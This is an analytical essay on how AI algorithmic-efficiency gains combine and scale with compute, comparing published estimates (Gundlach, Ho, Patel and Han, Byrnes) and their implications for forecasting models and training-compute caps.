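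The gap between multiplying and adding the gains depends on the total gain, not on the number of changes. The speedrun's 77 average gains of 4.6 percent multiply to a factor of 31 but add to a factor of only 4.5. Karpathy probably meant that each change still helped once the others were in place, which would rule out the strongest kinds of overlap. But if the agent kept each successful change before trying the next, as such a loop normally does, the changes had already passed that test on the small model before Karpathy saw them.

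It would also be difficult to measure an interaction ratio for changes this small. For four changes, the error in the ratio was √14 times the error in one run. For n changes it is

$$\sqrt{n+(n-1)^2+1}$$

times that error, because the old model's compute now has a net weight of n − 1. With 20 changes, this comes to almost 20. If each run is accurate to half a percent, the ratio has an error of about 10 percent, nearly as large as the whole saving. Most of the error comes from the old model, so running it 19 times would reduce the total to about 3 percent.

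The move from 12 to 24 layers is the more informative part of the result because it shows that a set of small tweaks can still help when depth doubles. Without the combined gain on the 12-layer model, we can't tell whether the benefit grew or shrank with depth.

### Whether the architecture gains grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues describe the changes that separate their modern transformer from the Retro Transformer as scale-invariant, because the two models have nearly the same exponent. Their fits for the reducible loss, mentioned earlier for the rounding problem, are

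$$\text{modern: } 86.2\,C^{-0.093}\qquad\text{Retro: } 74.9\,C^{-0.089}$$

To get the gain at any budget, we ask how much compute the modern model needs to match a Retro model trained with C. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{gain}(C)=\left(\frac{74.9}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.093}C^{\,0.004/0.093}\approx 0.22\times C^{0.043}$$

The exponent of 0.043 looks negligible, but it means that the gain grows by about 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. The right-hand column shows how far the answer could move if each published exponent is off by up to 0.0005 because of rounding:

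| Retro model's compute (FLOPs) | Gain from the published fits | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.97 | 0.67–1.41 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.19 | 0.78–1.81 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.45 | 0.90–2.31 |
| 10²² | 1.95 | 1.13–3.34 |

The gain is therefore about 1 at the smallest budget and about 2 at the largest, with a wide range around both. The rounding errors mostly move the whole column up or down together, so the growth from 10¹⁵ to 10²² FLOPs is much better determined, at between 1.7-fold and 2.4-fold. If we start from the gain of 1.33 that Gundlach and colleagues report at a loss of 5.3 and apply the same growth, we get about 2.6 at 10²² FLOPs, or 2.2 to 3.1 allowing for rounding.

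"Scale-invariant" fairly describes the results within the tested range, but it is not safe to assume the same beyond it. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. In the published fits, the gain rises from 1.08 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, where the fits start, to 1.22 at that largest budget, a change that modest tuning errors could produce or hide. A budget of 10²² FLOPs is almost five orders of magnitude larger still. The headline gain of 1.33 is also an extrapolation, but to smaller budgets, since a transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with only about 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

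The gap of 0.004 between the exponents may be an artefact. It is larger than the statistical error of the fits, which is at most 0.001 for any exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the assumed loss floor and the choice of data to matter more than this error. Slightly worse learning rates for the Retro Transformer at the larger sizes could alone produce such a gap. Either way, it is small compared with the gap of 0.026 between the modern transformer and the LSTM.

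They also infer that each change is scale-invariant on its own because all of them together barely shift the exponent. But the exponent could also stay nearly the same if some gains grow with scale while others shrink. The gain from a change such as rotary encoding could also differ in practice without these fits showing it, because large models train on much longer texts than the study used.

Growth this slow has little effect on how the savings combine. When a gain depends on compute, a second change can alter it by reducing the compute budget. With an exponent of 0.043, halving the budget lowers the gain by 3 percent, and a 31-fold reduction lowers it by only 14 percent. Extrapolating a gain from a laptop-sized experiment to a frontier model is a much bigger source of error.

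### Other changes at larger sizes

The nanoGPT study found the opposite trend, with the combined gain falling by about half from the compact model to the full one. If the gain fell by the same factor with the next increase in size, to about 240 million parameters, it would be 0.93, and layer normalisation and rotary encoding would be making the model worse. The decline can't continue at that rate, since nearly all large language models use both. Either the gain levels off or the coarse loss readings exaggerated the drop.

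The speedrun gives steadier results. It has a second, medium track for a 350-million-parameter model with a target loss of 2.92, and Gundlach found similar gains on both tracks, slightly larger on the small one. Most of the progress on the medium track came in essentially one step, when contributors scaled up what had worked on the small track. Training curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model show much the same pattern. This is fairly good evidence that a long series of changes can keep most of its combined gain when the model becomes ten times larger.

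Individual changes may still lose their gains in a larger model. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the changes are unlikely to scale. Gundlach also distinguishes gains that rise or fall steadily from tricks that work only at one size, such as a carefully adjusted learning rate. Contributors who retune for the larger model can replace those tricks with new ones, so the total gain can stay the same.

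For mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues use a constant gain of 2, a rough upper limit based on earlier comparisons. One comparison found slightly less than 2, and another, with equal compute, found substantially less. Another study reported more than 2 but didn't hold compute equal. Gundlach and colleagues ran no tests of their own because the part that assigns tokens to experts is hard to get working in very small models.

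The gain from mixture of experts may vary with scale. Krajewski and colleagues found in 2024 that the advantage of models with many small experts over ordinary models widens as the model and its training budget grow. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but leave them out because they fall mostly outside the period studied. "Mixture of experts" also covers a range of designs. Developers can use more experts in larger models, so a gain that grows with compute partly reflects changes in the method. If the gain does grow with scale, multiplying by 2 at every scale would overstate it in small models and understate it in large ones.

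The best evidence suggests that the gains from newer optimisers shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues found that the best of them were about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The older change from plain SGD to AdamW may have given a constant gain, since Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in scaling exponent between the two. However, their SGD runs were unstable and their models were much smaller.

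METR nonetheless gives Muon as an example of a speedrun invention whose benefits carry over to larger scales, because the developers of two very large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. Their adoption shows that Muon is worth using at that size, but not that it saves as much compute as in a small model, since even a 1.1x gain is attractive when a training run costs millions of dollars.

The table lists these trends alongside two others from earlier experiments. The rows use different measures of gain, so only the direction within each row is meaningful.

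| Change | Gain in the smaller test | Gain in the larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Modern over Retro Transformer | 0.97 (10¹⁵ FLOPs) | 1.95 (10²² FLOPs, extrapolated) |
| Extra normalising step, Chen and colleagues | 1.12 (10¹⁸ FLOPs) | 1.25 (10²⁰ FLOPs) |
| LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in nanoGPT | 3.48 (50 million parameters) | 1.80 (110 million) |
| Newer optimisers over AdamW | 1.4 (100 million parameters) | 1.1 (1.2 billion) |
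| Canon layers in GLA5, in tokens to match MMLU | 2.6 (1.3 billion parameters) | 1.3 (8 billion) |

The product of gains measured at small scale can match the combined gain at a larger scale by accident, because errors in the individual gains cancel. Going from 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters takes about 144 times as much compute if the tokens grow in proportion. By the published fits, the gain from the modern architecture would rise by a factor of 1.24 over that range, while the gain from a newer optimiser would fall by a factor of 1.27, so their product would hardly change. If both gains grew or both shrank, the errors would compound instead.

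The interaction ratio could be more stable across model sizes than the gains used to calculate it. It barely changed between the two nanoGPT sizes, although the overlap between Canon layers and the delta rule seemed to shrink in larger models. Nobody appears to have published an interaction ratio for compute in models anywhere near the size of the largest in use.

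## Using combined gains in forecasts

Researchers can estimate how much compute better algorithms have saved by comparing whole models from different dates, or by estimating a gain for each innovation introduced in between and multiplying the gains. Interactions between innovations don't bias the first estimate, because each model's components already work together, but they can bias the second, which multiplies gains that were estimated separately.

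### Totals from whole models

The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 comes from whole models. They started from the law for loss with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

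Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are growth rates estimated by the fit. Effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

If two innovations overlap, models that use both perform slightly worse than they otherwise would, which slightly lowers the fitted rate. The total is very uncertain for other reasons. At 8 months per halving, a 22,000-fold gain takes 9.6 years. Over the same period, a halving time of 14 months gives a gain of about 300-fold, and one of 5 months gives a gain of nearly 9 million-fold.

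The fit also assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. If the labs with the most data also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes the gains from both to data alone and underestimates algorithmic progress. If labs with better algorithms instead collect less data because they feel less need for it, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and algorithms was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

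Whitfill also estimates the size of the bias, but calls the estimate a first pass. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit has about 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, the rate could be nine times too high. Correcting for that would divide the logarithm of the gain by nine, which would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers alone saved more than that, so if the correction applies to parameters as well as data, selection bias can't explain the whole factor of nine. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset.

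A third problem is that larger models mostly came later, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues tried versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose. Much of the measured progress could therefore have come from a few algorithms whose gains grew with scale.

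Newer estimates from whole models vary even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach a given capability score. The median trend is a 16-fold saving per year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. A commenter on the essay objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute to make up for inefficient algorithms that later models could easily match them with less.

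### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000 by adding up known innovations. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for 2023, they get

$$352\times3.7\times2.6\approx3{,}360$$

The 352 is the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, and the 3.7 is the gain from switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data. The 2.6 combines a gain of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models with the 1.33 measured for the later transformer changes together. Multiplying the separate gains for those changes would have given 3.55 instead of 1.33, raising the 2.6 to about 7.1 and the total to about 9,200.

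Over 11 years, that moves the average doubling time for efficiency from about 11 months to 10. Other choices in the calculation matter more:

| Version of the calculation | Total gain | Doubling time over 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3,360 | 11.3 months |
| Separate gains multiplied (3.55) | 9,200 | 10.0 months |
| Combined gain from individual curves (2.7) | 7,000 | 10.3 months |
| LSTM–transformer exponent gap 25% smaller | 485 | 14.8 months |
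| LSTM–transformer exponent gap 25% larger | 35,860 | 8.7 months |

(By the same count, 22,000 would be a doubling every 9.1 months. The usual figure of 8 months assumes a slightly shorter period.)

The last two rows come from a sensitivity test by Gundlach and colleagues. Loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. They changed the gap between these exponents by a quarter while holding the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to its measured value. They also tried changing the exponent without adjusting the coefficient, and the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. That version is less informative because it fixes the curve at 1 FLOP, so the curve no longer passes through the measured losses.

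By interpolation, an error of about 0.003 in the LSTM's exponent would change the total as much as ignoring the interactions does. An error that size is larger than the statistical error, but imperfect tuning could cause it, since Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. The gain assumed for mixture-of-experts models matters about as much. If it is 7 at this scale, as one study cited by Forethought estimates, the total rises to nearly 12,000.

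This reconstruction multiplies fewer separate measurements than it appears to. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gap of about 1,300 between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, then used the calculated Chinchilla gain to split it into 352 and 3.7. Multiplying those two factors returns the original 1,300, so any interaction between them cancels. The factor of 1.33 is also a joint measurement, because it was measured on top of the Retro Transformer. Only the factor of 2 for mixture of experts comes from elsewhere.

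We can skip most of the multiplication by comparing the published curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer directly. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, they give a gain of about 3,600, or 7,200 with mixture of experts. But rounding in the two exponents alone could put the 3,600 figure anywhere from 1,600 to 8,200, so this comparison doesn't show that the published total is too low.

The main conclusion still holds. Gains that grow with scale make up 88 percent of the logarithm of the published total, and would still make up 79 percent if the separate gains were multiplied. The remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate is a factor of 6.5. Better tokenizers and data could account for most of it, since estimates of their gains in the literature multiply to about 5, but Gundlach and colleagues left out these gains because they considered them too uncertain.

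If the trend continues for five more years, compute savings would grow a further 40-fold with a doubling time of 11.3 months, or 64-fold with one of 10 months. The range from the exponent test is 17-fold to 119-fold.

### Progress relative to which model?

When a gain grows with compute, the total also depends on the model we compare with and on which model's compute budget we hold fixed. According to the published fits, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. If the LSTM has that budget instead, the Retro Transformer would need only about 1/230 as much compute to match it. The reconstruction evidently uses the first comparison, because its figure is 1,300.

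Growth rates depend even more on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same. Every model in the series has a gain of 2 over an ordinary modern transformer, so algorithmic progress is zero by that comparison, but the gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year.

The rise follows from the exponents. If the transformer trains with compute C, the compute an LSTM needs to match it is proportional to C raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Dividing by C gives

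$$\text{gain over the LSTM}\propto C^{0.39}$$

Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Under this formula, the gain grows by about 73 percent a year, roughly in line with their figure. The gain grows without any new invention in this example, because the LSTM falls further behind as the budget grows.

This also means small developers have benefited less. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period. By comparison, hardware that follows Moore's law improves about 32-fold in ten years.

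An LSTM is a reasonable starting point for a history because people used LSTMs, but it's a poor one for a forecast. Nobody plans to train an LSTM with 10²⁶ FLOPs, so knowing how much compute a transformer would save over an LSTM at that scale doesn't help us predict how much better next year's transformer will be than this year's.

### Ten ideas worth 1.2 each

Developers often think of future progress as a series of separate multipliers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", frequently small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2× and occasionally about 10×. He guessed that together they were worth about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× a year that his team had estimated in 2020. If the gains multiply, reaching 4× takes about eight ideas worth 1.2× each.

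Suppose a company has ten such ideas. If they multiply, the total is 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2×. If the logarithm of the gain shrinks as much as it did in the joint experiments, the answer could be quite different:

| How the company measured each gain | Experiment used for the correction | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| On top of all the earlier ideas | none needed | 6.2 |
| Added alone to the old model | full nanoGPT | 5.2 |
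| Added alone to the old model | Modern vs Retro, individual curves (derived) | about 12 |
| Removed alone from the new model | Modern vs Retro, individual curves | 4.2 |
| Removed alone from the new model | Modern vs Retro, fitted curves | 1.5 |

For example, the full nanoGPT model had a combined gain of 1.80, compared with 1.92 predicted from the separate gains. The logarithm of the combined gain is 90 percent of the logarithm of the predicted gain, and applying this correction to 6.2 gives 6.2^0.90, or 5.2. In the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues, the share is only 23 percent, which reduces 6.2 to 1.5. That correction applies only to gains from remove-one tests.

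Every estimate outside the first row also depends on a set of ten ideas losing the same share of its logarithmic gain as a set of three or four. This may overstate the gain from large sets, since ten ideas form 45 pairs. If each pair overlaps in proportion to the product of its two logarithmic gains, at the rate the nanoGPT result implies for layer normalisation and rotary encoding, the ten ideas combine to only 2.5×. The nanoGPT overlap may be entirely noise, so 2.5× is no better a prediction than 5.2×. But the calculation shows that ten changes can interact strongly even if two of them interact only weakly.

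At the 4.1-fold annual growth in compute used earlier, replacing 6.2 with 5.2 would shift a forecast date by about six weeks, and replacing it with 1.5 would shift the date by a year.

How the savings combine matters less if the company forecasts from its own past total gains. If its models' overall compute efficiency has improved 4-fold a year, that figure already includes the effect of any overlap between changes. Overlap would make the forecast too high only if future changes overlap more than past ones did.

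### What counts as a multiplier

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Amodei's figure can't be right for transformers as a whole. A four-fold gain each year for seven years would compound to about 16,000×. Even after allowing for slower progress in the early years, Byrnes takes the claim to mean a gain of at least 3,000×. He estimates that improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and good settings for it, total less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes 2× to 3× to mixture of experts, less than 1.5× to the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2× to everything they left out. Byrnes therefore also multiplies separate guesses to reach his low estimate, although he uses the joint result for the tested changes.

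Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the extra communication cuts this to 40 percent, and its engineers restore it to 60. They might call that a 1.5× multiplier, although utilisation is the same as before and the new chips already count as growth in compute. The same double counting happens if the company adopts a lower-precision number format that only its new chips support, since a buyer would see the saving as cheaper hardware.

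Amodei says his multipliers include more efficient ways of running models on hardware. That definition is sensible for someone who cares about dollars, but it would be a mistake to multiply his 4× by a separate estimate of growth in compute or of falling hardware prices.

The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen 600-fold, to $73 with nanochat. As a check, Byrnes splits this fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the fact that they do isn't evidence for any of them.

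Some commenters objected that Amodei meant 4× as the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up so much, given how many easy improvements were available in 2020. Another commenter listed methods from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, and put the gain from the Muon optimiser alone at about 2×, more than the 1.1 to 1.4× that Wen and colleagues found for the best new optimisers. One of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* replied that Muon and other recent methods fall outside its period, which ends in 2023. A further commenter pointed out that tiny models may miss much of the benefit of these changes, and Byrnes accepted that there could be inaccuracies.

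Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, responded in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. He calls Whitfill's criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and agrees that scaling up a handful of innovations may explain much of the measured progress. But he doubts that Gundlach and colleagues can extrapolate so far from such small experiments. He also notes that models improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

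Ho's best guess for all software progress, including post-training, is now about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. He admits that this looks strange, because the architectures of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look that different. The models came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 nearly a million times more efficient. He thinks better data explains most of the gain that architecture doesn't.

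### How much of it is data

Patel and Han tested that view directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

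Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. However, their compute gains don't multiply. The separate gains are 1.24× a year for recipes and 1.51× for data, which would make 1.87× together, but the measured joint gain is 1.57×. Over six years, the joint gain is a factor of 15, compared with 44 for the product. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data, the interaction ratio is about 0.34.

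The two findings can both be true. Additive effects can explain most of the variation across a grid even if the newest recipe with the newest data falls well short of the prediction, and measuring historical progress depends on that one combination. The shortfall is also uncertain, at a little over twice its standard error if the published error bars are treated as independent. Patel and Han expect the real errors for the recipes to be larger because they could tune only a few settings. Still, a forecaster who multiplied 12.0 by 3.7 would overestimate the combined saving by a factor of 3, slightly more than the factor of 2.7 in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

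The data result explains some totals better than others. Ho and colleagues' original study measured how well models predict fixed sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text, and Byrnes points out that better training data helps only slightly with that. It helps much more on benchmarks, which the newer estimates of 10× to 60× a year rely on. Some of those savings also depend on which compute we count. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, but only because BERT had already been trained.

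Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from worse text. They think the main value of the newer recipes was to make large training runs possible. A model that would become unstable or run out of memory at 10²⁵ FLOPs has no meaningful gain at that scale, and small experiments can't show this.

### How forecasting models use algorithmic progress

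Most forecasting models reduce these gains to one number. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses investment and hardware prices to estimate how many physical FLOPs a developer can afford, then adjusts the result for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors converted algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute, and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE later used the same method.

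*GATE* (2025) is Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. It multiplies physical compute by a software efficiency S, which grows with research spending I:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=\theta\,S^{-\varphi}\,I^{\lambda}$$

The constant θ sets the overall speed of progress, and λ sets the return to spending more. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as S rises. For example, if φ = 0.5, the same research budget produces a tenth of the growth rate once software is 100 times as efficient. The model doesn't multiply individual innovations, so it doesn't require an estimate of their interaction ratio. If new ideas increasingly overlap with old ones, φ should be larger.

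The formula can't represent a gain that depends on the size of the training run, because S is the same for every budget. Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations. GATE also multiplies by a factor for extra compute used when running a trained model. In one example, 100 times more of this compute counts as 10 times more training compute, however good the training algorithm is. The assumption that these two savings multiply is also untested.

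*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links algorithms to compute in a different way. It predicts the length of tasks that AI can complete from the product AC, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithms. A grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where E is the compute spent on experiments. For A to grow at a steady rate, the falling term A^−β must offset the rising term E^λ, so A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If growth in experiment compute halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves as well. But A still doesn't depend on C. If the gains from better algorithms are larger in bigger training runs, a slowdown in compute would hurt more than this model predicts, because each new algorithm would also be worth less than expected.

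The *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates how long each step would take if humans did the research and training compute didn't grow, then divides by the factor by which AI speeds up the research. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* defends the idea that compute need not be a bottleneck by pointing out that about half of AI scaling since 2020 was algorithmic progress. That argument is weaker if much of this progress came from running the same algorithms at larger scale, because the historical rate would then include the effect of growing compute, and the forecast needs a rate for fixed compute.

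### If training compute stops growing

Tillman compares the two rates in his Forethought essay on scale-dependent algorithms, using figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that differ from those in its current version. He estimates that the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Holding compute fixed raises the doubling time from about 7 months to 13. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress since then at a fixed budget would be much slower than the 13-month doubling time suggests.

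This bears on the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software, become better researchers and so improve it faster, without needing more chips. In the standard model, as Ho describes it, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Existing estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

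Ho thinks the estimates of r need correcting in both directions. Many of them assume that software improves 3-fold a year. If the true rate is 10-fold, the same research produced more progress, so r is higher. Ho says it would be several times higher, though the ratio of the logarithms is only about 2.1. But the estimates also credit research with gains that came from larger training runs. By Tillman's figures, holding compute fixed removes about half of the logarithmic gain, which would halve r and roughly cancel the first correction. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but still possible.

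Tillman argues that scale dependence could raise or lower forecasts of algorithmic progress. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that future progress will be too. But larger compute budgets may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, and we know little about how many there are. An explosion that began when training runs used 10³² FLOPs could draw on ideas that are useless at 10²⁷. This possibility seems to justify wider uncertainty, but it's hard to see why it should raise the central estimate.

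If most progress is in data, r depends on how quickly AI systems can produce better data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many such improvements by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that a shortage of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

The rate at fixed compute also matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Tillman discusses a proposal to cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs, which assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would be as good as one with 240 times the compute today. The factor would be about 10 at the joint rate of 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured, and less than 4 at Byrnes's 30 percent a year. At these lower rates, a cap would remain effective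 for much longer, and governments would have less reason to also restrict research.

The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow, looks harder because a scale-dependent algorithm gets easier to notice as budgets grow. Tillman describes such a plan, called AI 2040, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOPs by 2035. He argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one.
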